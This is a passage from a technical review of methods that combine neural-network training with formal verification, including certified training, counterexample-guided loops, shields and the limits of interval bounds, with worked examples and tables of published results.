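Most of the ordinary network's failures were probably violations, so the increase from 1 proof to 92 is not strong evidence that ordinary training causes "unknown" verdicts. Liu and colleagues report that checks ending in a proof or a timeout took 178.4 seconds on average, while the average over all checks was 49.6 seconds. At most 28% of the checks can therefore have ended in a proof or a timeout. The rest, at least 145 of the 200, must have ended quickly with a counterexample.

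The same calculation gives at most 54 timeouts for the ordinary network and at most 52 for the network with 92 proofs, so the number of undecided images may have hardly changed. Many images that had counterexamples in the ordinary network had none in the other, and the verifier could prove it. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images, also achieved much of this. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, one version led to 79 proofs at an accuracy of 69.6%.

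#### The same robustness, with and without proofs

Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are a better test of the claim because they include networks that are about equally hard to attack. Here each pixel could change by up to 0.2 of its range, the network had nearly two million parameters, and the verifier had 120 seconds for each of 1,000 images.

With adversarial training alone, the network classified 95.5% of images correctly under attack, but α,β-CROWN proved only 0.2% of its properties. For the great majority of images, the attack failed but α,β-CROWN could not prove the property. When Liu and colleagues added the consistency penalty for the first half of training, the proven share rose to 83.4% and the average time fell from 113 seconds to 25. Accuracy under attack was almost unchanged at 95.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

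This is strong evidence that training can determine whether a proof is feasible. The architecture, verifier and time limit were the same, and both networks were about equally robust to the attack. Liu and colleagues fixed the random seed, so small differences in their tables may be due to chance, but a difference of more than 80 percentage points surely isn't. But when the pixels could change by up to 0.3, even the combined method allowed proofs for only 4.4% of the images.

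Liu and colleagues chose a training method to make verification easier, but they computed no formal bounds during training and ran α,β-CROWN only on the finished networks. Their result supports training with verification in mind, which is a more modest proposal than a training-verification loop. It doesn't show that a verifier has to take part in training.

Chaudhury and colleagues did use bounds during training, and they found a similar effect in controllers. They trained two policies for a simulated vehicle, one with a large penalty on the size of the computed bounds and one with a small penalty. The policies followed nearly identical paths in simulation, but the same verifier computed much tighter bounds for the one trained with the large penalty. A slower verifier could have produced tight bounds for the other policy too, but a controller that has to recheck its safety while it runs may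 not have time to run it.

### One set of weights, and harm before the check

A proof covers only the weights the verifier examined, so it may no longer hold after a later update or after the rounding that occurs when the developer converts the model for different hardware. Verifying during training has the same problem, since the next gradient step also changes the weights.

Harm during training is a more direct reason not to wait until training ends to check a system. A robot can crash while it is still learning, so any protection has to be in place as it explores.

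### What an earlier check cannot fix

Some gaps remain no matter when verification happens. For example, the property being checked can be wrong. Of the 36 violations that Reluplex found in the ACAS Xu networks, 35 were of the same property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that these violations were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is distant.

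If a training loop had automatically treated each of those 35 counterexamples as an error, it would have trained the networks to stop doing something harmless, possibly at the expense of something useful. The check after training gave people a chance to look at the failures and question the property. Developers can build the same review into a loop, but they have to plan for it, because a model that has learned to satisfy a wrong property passes the final check and leaves no failures to review.

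The set of checked properties can also be incomplete. Even if every network satisfied all ten ACAS Xu properties, that would not prove that the aircraft avoid each other. Each property constrains the advice in one kind of situation, but whether the aircraft collide depends on how both move as the advice changes. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of the aircraft's motion to find out whether following the advice prevents collisions.

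That kind of proof needs a mathematical description of the environment, which may also be wrong. Urban and Miné note that a model-checking result holds for the simplified model someone has written, and not necessarily for the original system. For example, one benchmark in the 2025 competition tests whether a neural-network controller keeps a drone stable, but it represents the drone's motion with a small neural network, which its developers trained to approximate the usual equations. This removes the trigonometric functions that make verification difficult. A successful proof therefore applies only to the approximation, and someone has to show separately that the approximation is close enough to a real drone.

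An accurate description can also become outdated. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports experiments on four control tasks in which new obstacles appear at random places after deployment. The original safety proof was correct, but only for an environment without those obstacles. The paper proposes repairing the affected part of the safety certificate, the function originally used to prove that the controller avoids unsafe states.

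Checking during training does not close any of these gaps, because a verifier that runs a thousand times uses the same property and environment description as one that runs once at the end.

| Gap | Does an earlier check help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A violation leaves the fault in the model | Often | The result can influence the weights while the model is still learning, though a penalty doesn't guarantee a correct final model. Repair after training may be enough for a small fault. |
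| The verifier returns "unknown" | Often | Training can produce fewer unstable neurons and tighter bounds. Some methods do this without running a verifier during training. |
| A proof covers one set of weights | Only indirectly | Any later change to the weights calls for a new proof, but a model that is easy to verify is cheaper to check again. |
| The model causes harm while it learns | Yes, if the check restricts its actions | Examining the weights doesn't stop an unsafe action that the learner is about to take. |
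| The property is wrong or missing | No | The model learns to meet the same faulty requirement, or nobody checks the requirement that matters. |
| The description of the environment is wrong | No | Proofs during and after training rely on the same description. |

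## What do the proposals for a training-verification loop ask for?

People who propose training-verification loops agree that verification should influence what a model learns, but they ask for different things. Some want more research on the idea, some want software that connects existing tools, and one wants agents that keep verifying their own model of the world for as long as they operate. Some methods mentioned in these proposals run a formal check only after training.

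### Who has proposed what

Newcomb and Ochoa list "integrated training-verification loops" first among their research directions, but they give the idea only two sentences. They want formal checks during training that allow "corrective adjustments in real time". They don't say what a check would examine, what an adjustment would change, or how the check could keep pace with training. Two of their other suggestions would make a loop easier to build: algorithms that decide how much precision to give up for speed, and verification toolkits that need little extra code to plug into PyTorch or TensorFlow, the usual software for training networks.

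In *Position*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on AI governance, Singh and Chawla list three uses of formal methods: proving properties of trained models, guiding a model's updates during training, and explaining how a model works. Guiding the updates means moving the model towards a safety property, without guaranteeing that it will end up with that property. The abstract of a 2026 keynote at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, also lists training safer models as one use of new formal frameworks for frontier AI.

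The idea is older than these papers. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) set out a research programme for AI systems that provably satisfy mathematical requirements. Two of the five challenges it described concern learning: a verifier has to account for how a system will change as new data arrives, and researchers need formal methods that can generate training data systematically. It also cited existing work on control in which engineers first compute a safety envelope, the conditions within which the system stays safe, and a learning algorithm then tunes the controller inside it.

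A later revision of the programme makes correct-by-construction design one of the five challenges. This means verifying a system while designing it, so that the finished system already meets its specification. Chip designers do something similar when they alternate between verification and the steps that turn a high-level description into a circuit. For a learned component, the revision suggests pairing the learner with an "oracle" that answers its queries, such as a program that looks for ways the component's mistakes could make the whole system fail. If the component detects obstacles for a car's emergency brake, the program would look for situations where its mistakes let the car get too close to something. The revision also says that correct-by-construction methods for AI are at an early stage.

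Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, describe a "continuous verification cycle", a term they take from earlier work by Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz. Developers train a network, try to prove that it has a desired property, and retrain it with that property as a goal if the proof fails. Casadio and colleagues argue that developers should choose the property first and then a training method to suit it. They note that common training methods each aim at a slightly different version of robustness, often without stating it, so developers can train a network for one version and then verify it against another.

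Cordeiro and colleagues think this mismatch is a problem for programming-language researchers. They describe training and verification as parallel pipelines. For training, developers turn a property into something the network can optimise, and for verification they write it again in a format that verifiers accept. No established tool ensures that the two versions agree, or that the network a verifier examines behaves like the code that eventually runs.

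Cordeiro and colleagues compare eight existing tools, of which only Vehicle supports training. Vehicle is a specification language that can translate a written property into both a training loss and queries for a verifier. The comparison covers only tools, and they note separately that researchers already train networks with interval bounds. Ideally, they would like a single language for the training code, the property and the proof, but they admit that it would struggle to displace established software. Their short-term goal is therefore a compiler that passes each task to an existing tool and relies on a formal description of what that tool does.

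The most ambitious proposal is for agents that learn by acting. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) calls the "train-then-verify" approach "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" when goals and environments keep changing. Delgrange proposes instead that an agent learn a world model, meaning a model of how its environment responds to its actions, in a form that a verifier can analyse. As the agent learns, the verifier checks this model against a specification, and the result guides the agent or corrects its policy. The verifier could also issue a certificate at any time, stating whether the specification holds in the world model and how closely that model matches the real environment.

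This is a research agenda, not a working system. Delgrange sees it as in line with the aims of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Seshia co-wrote.

### What flows back to the learner?

We can compare the main options using the small network from earlier, y = w1·ReLU(x) + w2·ReLU(−x). When both weights are 1, the network violates the property "y ≤ 0.8 for every x from −1 to 1".

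The loop can return a **gradient**. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of w1 + w2 on the output, which is 2 at the start. If the developer adds the excess over 0.8 to the loss, gradient steps lower both weights until their sum is 0.8. If the weights start equal and the loss has no other terms, each ends at 0.4. But the property would hold with both weights at 0.8, so the loose bound made the network change more than necessary.

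The verifier can return a **counterexample**. Suppose it finds x = 1, where the output is 1, and the developer adds this input to the training data with a target output of 0.7. Training on it lowers w1 but leaves w2 at 1, because the second unit is off when x is positive. The network still fails at x = −1, and the developer learns this only when the verifier runs again.

The verifier can return a **veto** on an action. If y is a speed command, a shield can replace every command above 0.8 with a permitted one. This works even if the weights never change. The learner experiences only permitted speeds, which affects what it learns, but the network may still produce unsafe commands that the shield has to catch. The replacement doesn't have to be a good action. In one system that Newcomb and Ochoa review, the guard picks at random from the safe actions.

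Finally, the developer can impose a **limit on the weights**. After each gradient step, the developer resets any weight above 0.8 to 0.8, so the property holds throughout training without a verifier. Larger networks rarely have such a convenient condition. Casadio and colleagues mention a more general version, which restricts each layer's weights to limit its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

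Delgrange's proposal doesn't fit neatly under any of these, because the verifier can reject a whole update to the policy. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified.

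Safe policy improvement is an existing technique that could help. The agent keeps a set of world models consistent with its data, and it accepts a new policy only if the policy is provably an improvement under every model. Suppose the robot has taken the shortcut 20 times without meeting a forklift. A model with no forklifts fits this record, but so does a model in which the robot meets a forklift on one trip in ten, since that would still produce 20 clear trips about 12% of the time. If the shortcut is worse than the old route under the second model, the robot keeps the old route.

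The technique guarantees only that a new policy performs no worse than the old one, so an unsafe starting policy can stay unsafe. It also needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to large environments. Delgrange cites recent theory that extends it to deep learning, but notes that this theory doesn't yet offer practical algorithms in which the agent uses its world model to choose actions.

### How often does the verifier run?

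A check at every training step has to be very fast. At the competition's limit of 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu check, checking after each of 20,000 training steps could take about 27 days. Methods that compute bounds at every step therefore use something close to interval arithmetic, even though the bounds are loose.

Verifying only once per round, with many training steps in between, lets the developer use a slower, more exact verifier. But the network may learn something that violates the property, and further training may build on it for a whole round before anyone notices.

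Casadio and colleagues recommend using attacks while tuning the training method, then the verifier to confirm the result. Attacks take less computation than proofs, and they show gradual progress when the verifier would prove almost nothing. Even a single round of verification was so demanding in their experiments that they cut the hidden layer from 100 neurons to 30 so that Marabou, their verifier, could handle the networks.

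Shields avoid most of this work because the proof comes before training, and the shield then only has to compare each proposed action with the proof's result. The hard part is obtaining the model of the environment that the proof relies on. Delgrange objects that shields and similar methods assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

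In Delgrange's own proposal, when the margin by which the agent meets its specification falls below a threshold, the verifier can send the agent to explore the doubtful region, request more data or refine the world model. This would concentrate effort where the guarantee is weakest, but it requires a trustworthy estimate of the margin. Delgrange says that current estimates of a world model's error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, neither of which a learning agent has.

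### What is guaranteed when training stops?

The methods also differ in whether they end with a proof or only with a model that is more likely to pass one.

| Method | What flows back | When the check runs | What holds when training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds in the loss (certified training) | A gradient | At every step, on some of the training inputs | The model is more likely to pass; the bounds cover only the inputs and weights used to compute them |
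| Requirement written as a loss | A gradient | No formal check during training; the loss uses sampled or attacked inputs | The model is more likely to pass |
| Counterexample-guided training | Inputs that break the property | Once per round | A proof, if the last verdict was "proven"; otherwise a model that may be more likely to pass |
| Shield | A veto on an action | A proof in advance, then a quick comparison at each action | Actions are safe while the shield is active and if its model of the environment is right; the network alone has no guarantee |
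| Limits on the weights | A limit on the weights | After every step | A proof of whatever the limit implies, which may be weaker than the property needed |
| Verified world model (a proposal) | Rejected updates, corrections and requests for data | As the agent revises its model | A certificate for the learned model, with an estimate of that model's error |

A requirement written as a loss becomes part of a training-verification loop if developers verify the network afterwards and retrain when the proof fails, which is how Casadio and colleagues use it. The loss alone is not a loop, because no formal result reaches the learner. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of loss the weakest form of property-based training, and say that certified training gives stronger guarantees but can express fewer kinds of property.

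### Why most loops still need a final check

When a method returns a gradient, training usually trades off the requirement against accuracy. Casadio and colleagues add the ordinary loss to 0.2 times a loss for violating the requirement, so training can end in a compromise that fully achieves neither goal. The second loss also depends on inputs found by an attack, so it can miss violations at other inputs.

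They tested the results on photographs of clothing and on German traffic signs. In each case they trained one network in the ordinary way and three with different requirements, then asked Marabou for proofs on 200 test images while each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The first number in each cell is for clothing and the second for traffic signs:

| Requirement used in training | Proven: the label stays correct | Proven: the output moves by at most 10 |
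|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0% |
| The score of the right class stays above 0.52 | 2% / 1% | 1% / 0% |
| The output moves by at most 10 | 2% / 3% | 65.8% / 24% |
| The output moves by at most 10 times the change in the input | 34% / 4.5% | 100% / 97% |

The networks in the third row were trained for exactly the property in the last column, yet Marabou proved it for only about two thirds of the clothing images and a quarter of the traffic signs. Random sampling would not have revealed this shortfall. Casadio and colleagues report that sampled inputs satisfied this kind of property 100% of the time, and they warn that such figures are deceptively high.

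Training for a stricter requirement than the property that matters may improve the odds, judging by the fourth row. With pixel changes of at most 0.1, the requirement in that row lets the output move by at most 1, a tenth of what the property allows. The networks seem to have missed the strict requirement, which Marabou couldn't prove for any image, while nearly always meeting the looser one. But a proof that the output moves by at most 10 does little to guarantee the label, since a change of that size may be enough to put another class ahead. This probably explains how 97% of the traffic signs could pass the looser test when only 4.5% passed the test on the label.

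The second row shows how the requirement used in training can drift away from the property that developers want to verify. "The right class has the highest score" doesn't give a useful gradient, so Casadio and colleagues used a substitute from earlier work that requires the right class to score above 0.52. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the substitute is stricter than the original, because no other class can then score above 0.48. But Marabou couldn't handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the networks they verified have scores between −100 and 100. On that scale, the right class can easily meet the substitute requirement with a score of 0.6 while another class scores 5. Casadio and colleagues don't say whether this affected their results, but it may be one reason training with the substitute helped so little.

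Certified training avoids the weakness of sampled inputs, since its bounds cover every allowed change to a training input. It still needs a final check because the bounds don't cover other inputs or weights that change later.

Counterexample-guided training can finish with a proof because its last round verifies the finished network. The proof applies only if the developer stops when the verifier returns "proven" and deploys the same weights. A loop that runs out of time leaves a network with known or unknown violations.

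## How can a proven bound become part of the training loss, and what does it cost?

Certified training computes a proven limit on how badly a network can do near each training example and uses that limit as part of the loss. The limit is a function of the weights, so gradient steps can lower it like any other loss. Networks trained this way are much easier to verify, but they misclassify more ordinary images. Nearly all the measurements come from image classifiers tested on small changes to pixels.

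### From the worst case to an upper bound

Ordinary training lowers the loss L(f(x), y) at each training input x with right answer y. A robust network also needs a low loss at every nearby input, so the quantity to minimise is the worst-case loss:

max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel

Researchers usually write the perturbation radius, ε, as a fraction of 255, the maximum pixel value. A radius of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to about 3% of its range.

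Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, which rules it out at every training step. Adversarial training approximates it from below. It runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. The developer then trains on the image the attack ends with, although a worse one may exist. Certified training approximates the maximum from above, with a bound that no allowed image can exceed. The true value lies between the two:

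loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from proven bounds

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an upper bound below log 2 (about 0.69) proves robustness, because a misclassified input always has a loss of at least log 2.

### Interval bounds the network can learn from

The earlier hand calculation pushed a lower and an upper limit through the small network. In a large network it is quicker to track the centre μ of each interval and its radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the rules are:

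- μ′ = W·μ + b
- r′ = |W|·r

Here |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits after a ReLU are max(0, lower) and max(0, upper).

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3, no bias, and inputs of 1 ± 0.2 and 0.5 ± 0.2. Its weighted sum has centre 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the sum lies in [−0.5, 1.5] and the unit's output lies in [0, 1.5].

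These calculations use only addition, multiplication, absolute values and maxima, much like the network itself, so standard training software can compute how each limit changes with each weight. They also take little extra computation. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues point out in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018) that the bounds can be computed alongside an ordinary pass through the network with constant overhead.

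The same method works for other purposes. Chaudhury and colleagues' controllers, described earlier, learned from bounds on where a vehicle could go. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trains networks that stand in for a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem. Unstable neurons slow the solver down, so Tsay penalises both them and wide intervals during training. This and a related penalty cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy.

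### From class scores to a loss

A classifier outputs one score per class and chooses the highest. Robustness depends on the margin, which is the right class's score minus the score of each rival class. Suppose the interval bounds put the right class's score between 2 and 4 and its only rival's between 0.5 and 1.5. The margin is then at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the network classifies every allowed image correctly.

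Certified training turns this into a loss by putting the lower limit on each margin into the cross-entropy formula in place of the network's actual margin. With a single rival, the formula is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The lower limit of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, while the margin at the centre of the two intervals, 2, gives 0.13. Training on the larger loss pushes the network to raise the lower limit, even when the unaltered image is already safe.

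Bounding the two scores separately can make the bound on their margin looser than necessary. If the right class scores 2h and its rival scores h, with h between 0.5 and 1, separate intervals give a worst-case margin of 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the scores first gives a margin of h, which is at least 0.5. The last layer is usually linear, so a developer can build this subtraction into it with little extra computation.

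### Starting with a small perturbation

Interval bounds are often useless on an untrained network. In a unit with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, positive and negative contributions largely cancel in the interval's centre but always add up in its radius, so an input radius of r becomes 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. A ReLU halves the radius of an interval centred on zero, leaving 5r, and the next layer multiplies that by ten again. By the fourth layer, the intervals are 1,250 times as wide as at the input. Training on a loss based on such intervals mostly shrinks the network's weights, regardless of the input images.

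Developers therefore start with ε at zero and increase it gradually. Dvijotham and colleagues increased it linearly over the first half of training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the schedule that recent papers use. Developers first train with the ordinary loss for a few passes through the data, then increase ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up period and linearly after that. They sometimes get better results by ending with a training radius larger than the one they plan to verify.

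In the original version of interval training, the loss also changes over time. It is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the verified loss, and κ falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows.

### The small network, trained on its own bounds

In the earlier example, a penalty on the interval limit w1 + w2 reduced both weights of the small network to 0.4, although the property "y ≤ 0.8" would have held with both at 0.8. To measure the added error, suppose the training data cover x evenly from −1 to 1 and the right answer is |x|.

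Suppose the loss is the mean squared error plus λ times the amount by which the interval limit exceeds 0.8, where λ sets the bound's weight. If λ is above 0.2, training lowers the limit to 0.8.

Compared with the exact requirement, the loose bound then costs a factor of nine in squared error:

| Training | w1 and w2 | Interval limit on y | True maximum of y | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
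| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interval penalty, λ above 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.120 |
| Interval penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.030 |
| Exact requirement | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.013 |

The network in the λ = 0.1 row has the property, but interval arithmetic can't prove it because the bound it gives, 1.4, is above 0.8. A verifier that splits the range at x = 0 can prove it. Training lightly on a loose bound and then verifying with a more exact method gave a quarter of the error. Much of the progress in certified training has come from doing this on a larger scale.

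### How the methods developed

An early method by Wong and Kolter bounded the worst-case loss with a dual problem, which introduces auxiliary variables. Any permitted values of these variables give a valid upper bound. Better values give tighter bounds, but finding good ones meant solving an optimisation problem for every training example.

Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network, the verifier, to predict those numbers. In their version, any numbers give a valid bound, so a bad prediction only makes the bound looser. The two networks learn together, one to classify images and the other to tighten the bound. On MNIST, their method took 6 minutes to match results that had taken Wong and Kolter 5 hours on a slightly weaker graphics card. If the verifier always predicts zero, the method reduces to plain interval bounds.

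Gowal and colleagues then trained on interval bounds alone, the method researchers usually call IBP training. It needed hundreds of passes through the data while ε grew. CROWN-IBP (2020) computes intervals for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the output, then shifts towards intervals alone as training goes on. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the period over which ε grows by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals from growing too wide.

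Newer methods mix attacks with bounds. The loss in MTL-IBP (2024) is α times the verified loss plus (1 − α) times the loss from an attack. SABR (2023) runs an attack, draws a small box around the image it finds, and computes interval bounds for that box only. These bounds are not sound for the worst case, because they ignore most of the allowed images.

The small network shows why SABR can still help. An attack might find x = 1, and SABR might then use a small nearby box such as [0.8, 1]. The second hidden unit is off throughout that box, so the interval limit on y is exactly w1, and training lowers w1 to 0.8 and no further. Once w2 is the larger weight, the attack finds x = −1 and training lowers w2 in the same way. If the penalty is strong enough, both weights settle at 0.8, the best answer the property allows. Bounds on these small boxes don't prove anything about the whole range, so someone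 still has to verify the finished network.

The latest methods train a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher while also lowering an interval bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-DIST, which trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the student to match its class probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the original. This gives the student a finite target, whereas with a plain right-or-wrong label it would have to keep increasing the margin indefinitely.

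### What the proofs cost in accuracy

Researchers report standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images the network gets right, and certified accuracy, the share it gets right with a proof that no allowed change to the image alters the answer. The usual test sets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes.

Each cell in the table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The figures for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos. They list two settings per method in each column, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The other rows come from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

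| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
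| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SORTNET (not a ReLU network) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

The adversarially trained networks are AD-CERT's teachers, so comparing them with the AD-CERT row shows fairly directly how much standard accuracy is lost. On CIFAR-10, it falls by 9.5 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and by almost 20 at 8/255. On MNIST, it falls by less than one point.

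It would be a mistake to read "about 0" as "not robust". At 2/255, the teacher resists AutoAttack, a strong set of standard attacks, on 72.4% of images, and the student on only 68.4%. On CIFAR-10, then, certified training made the network slightly less robust to known attacks and much easier to prove robust. ("About 0" is also a rough figure. Melis and colleagues tried the first ten images for each teacher, gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each, and got no proofs.)

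For a comparison that includes ordinary training, the older experiments by Dvijotham and colleagues are useful because they used the same small architecture throughout. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, which is close to 8/255, they found:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 61.0% | 31.9% | 0% |
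| With a learned verifier | 48.6% | 32.7% | 26.7% |

Certified accuracy for ReLU networks at about this radius rose from 26.7% to roughly 36% in the eight years to 2026, which is slow progress, and the newer networks are also deeper. SORTNET does better at 8/255 because its architecture limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, but it does much worse at the smaller radii.

In exchange for the lost accuracy, developers also get a faster final check. Dvijotham and colleagues got nearly the best possible bounds on their MNIST network with 15 milliseconds of verification per image. Certified training can also reduce the number of unstable neurons, and *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) notes that this suits verifiers based on branch and bound.

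#### A contrary result

One experiment seems to show that IBP training doesn't work on CIFAR-10 at all. In *Veriphi*, a project that grew out of a hackathon, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report 1% verified accuracy at a radius of 0.006 for both IBP and ordinary training, compared with 67% for adversarial training. They conclude that developers should choose the training method to suit the dataset.

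There are good reasons to doubt this. They trained the IBP network at a radius of 2/255 and the adversarial network at 8/255, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the training radius. Their percentages also look wrong. On MNIST, the IBP network's verified accuracy rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A proof for the larger radius also covers the smaller one, so a single network's true verified accuracy can't rise with the radius. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial network reaches 94% at the smallest radius, which is higher than the standard accuracy of Melis and colleagues' teacher. Perhaps the figures count stable predictions whether or not they are correct. The IBP row in the table above is much better evidence.

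### What retuning changed

Certified training has many settings, including how long ε grows, how much weight the bound gets, and how strong the attack is. Most papers report a single combination, often one the developers found by hand. Nearly every setting trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so a method can look better merely because its developers chose a more favorable tradeoff.

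Kaulen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves instead. For each method, they looked for the Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. An automatic search tried 300 configurations per method on each benchmark, using fast incomplete verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best configurations, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

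The older methods were much better than their reputation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original CROWN-IBP paper reported 71.5% standard and 54.0% certified accuracy, while the search found a version with 76.8% and 59.9%. To check that the gain didn't come from better software, Kaulen and colleagues also retrained networks with the published settings and got roughly the published results. One thing that helped was the gradual shift from ordinary to verified loss (the κ schedule), which later papers had dropped as unnecessary.

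At 8/255, progress since the first IBP paper has been marginal, and the methods are so close that plain IBP is still among the best when standard accuracy matters more. At smaller radii, the newer methods are clearly ahead. SABR is generally better for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy.

This makes it harder to tell how much the teacher-based methods add. Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on every benchmark, but most of their baselines are older published results. Against the retuned versions, AD-CERT leads by only about half a point on CIFAR-10, and Kaulen and colleagues regard differences of up to half a point as noise. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP beats AD-CERT by 2.5 points. AD-CERT might also improve with as much tuning, so the comparison isn't settled.

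A more basic problem with nearly all these numbers is that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic", but followed it so that their figures would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, since the validation set took a fifth of the training data. But their conclusion that published scores are too high seems right, and it applies to their own main results too.

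Comparing networks fairly also takes a lot of computing time. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for one benchmark took 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing the Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to verify a few more images.

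### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

In the small network, a tighter bound would clearly have helped. The linear bounds from the earlier hand calculation give an upper limit of max(w1, w2), which is exact, so training on them would lead to 0.8·|x| instead of 0.4·|x|. For large networks, however, training on interval bounds usually gives better results than training on linear bounds, even though interval bounds are among the loosest.

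*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) explains this with two other properties of a bound, continuity and sensitivity. A bound is continuous if a small change in the weights changes it only slightly, and its sensitivity is roughly how sharply it reacts to such changes. Gradient descent depends on both properties, but a verifier that runs once on fixed weights needs neither.

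A single ReLU shows how a bound can jump as the weights change. Suppose its input z lies between −1 and some upper limit u. A common method bounds the output h from below with the line h ≥ z when u is above 1, because that line then fits more closely overall, and with h ≥ 0 otherwise. The guaranteed minimum of h is therefore 0 at u = 0.99 but −1 at u = 1.01. A tiny change in the weights can move the bound by a whole unit, and the gradient on either side of the jump doesn't reflect it. Interval arithmetic gives a minimum of 0 in both cases.

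Jovanović and colleagues also tried modifying existing bounds to fix their weak points. This was difficult, because improving one property often made another worse.

Another part of the explanation is that the network adapts to the bound. Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues (2024) showing that training with IBP makes interval bounds tighter on the resulting network, while training without it doesn't. An interval bound that is very loose on an ordinary network can therefore be fairly tight on one trained to keep intervals narrow. Keeping them narrow heavily restricts the weights, which helps explain the lost accuracy.

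The paradox doesn't always hold, though. In Dvijotham and colleagues' experiments, the learned verifier beat plain interval bounds on all three datasets. On photographs of house numbers, for example, it reduced the proven error rate from 45.9% to 41.5%. In the retuned results for CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP does clearly better than IBP at 2/255, where Kaulen and colleagues found that it worked best when it kept more of its tighter linear bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, it had to drop them almost completely. Tighter bounds may therefore be worth the extra effort when the perturbation is small.

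### What interval bounds can't prove

Training can make intervals tighter, but in general it can't remove all their looseness, however large or well trained the network is. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove.

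The small network can be used to see how this happens. Add one more layer, so that the output becomes y = 0.8 − ReLU(0.8 − h1 − h2), where h1 and h2 are the two hidden units from before. This network computes |x|, capped at 0.8. For x from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives:

- h1 + h2 lies in [0, 2]
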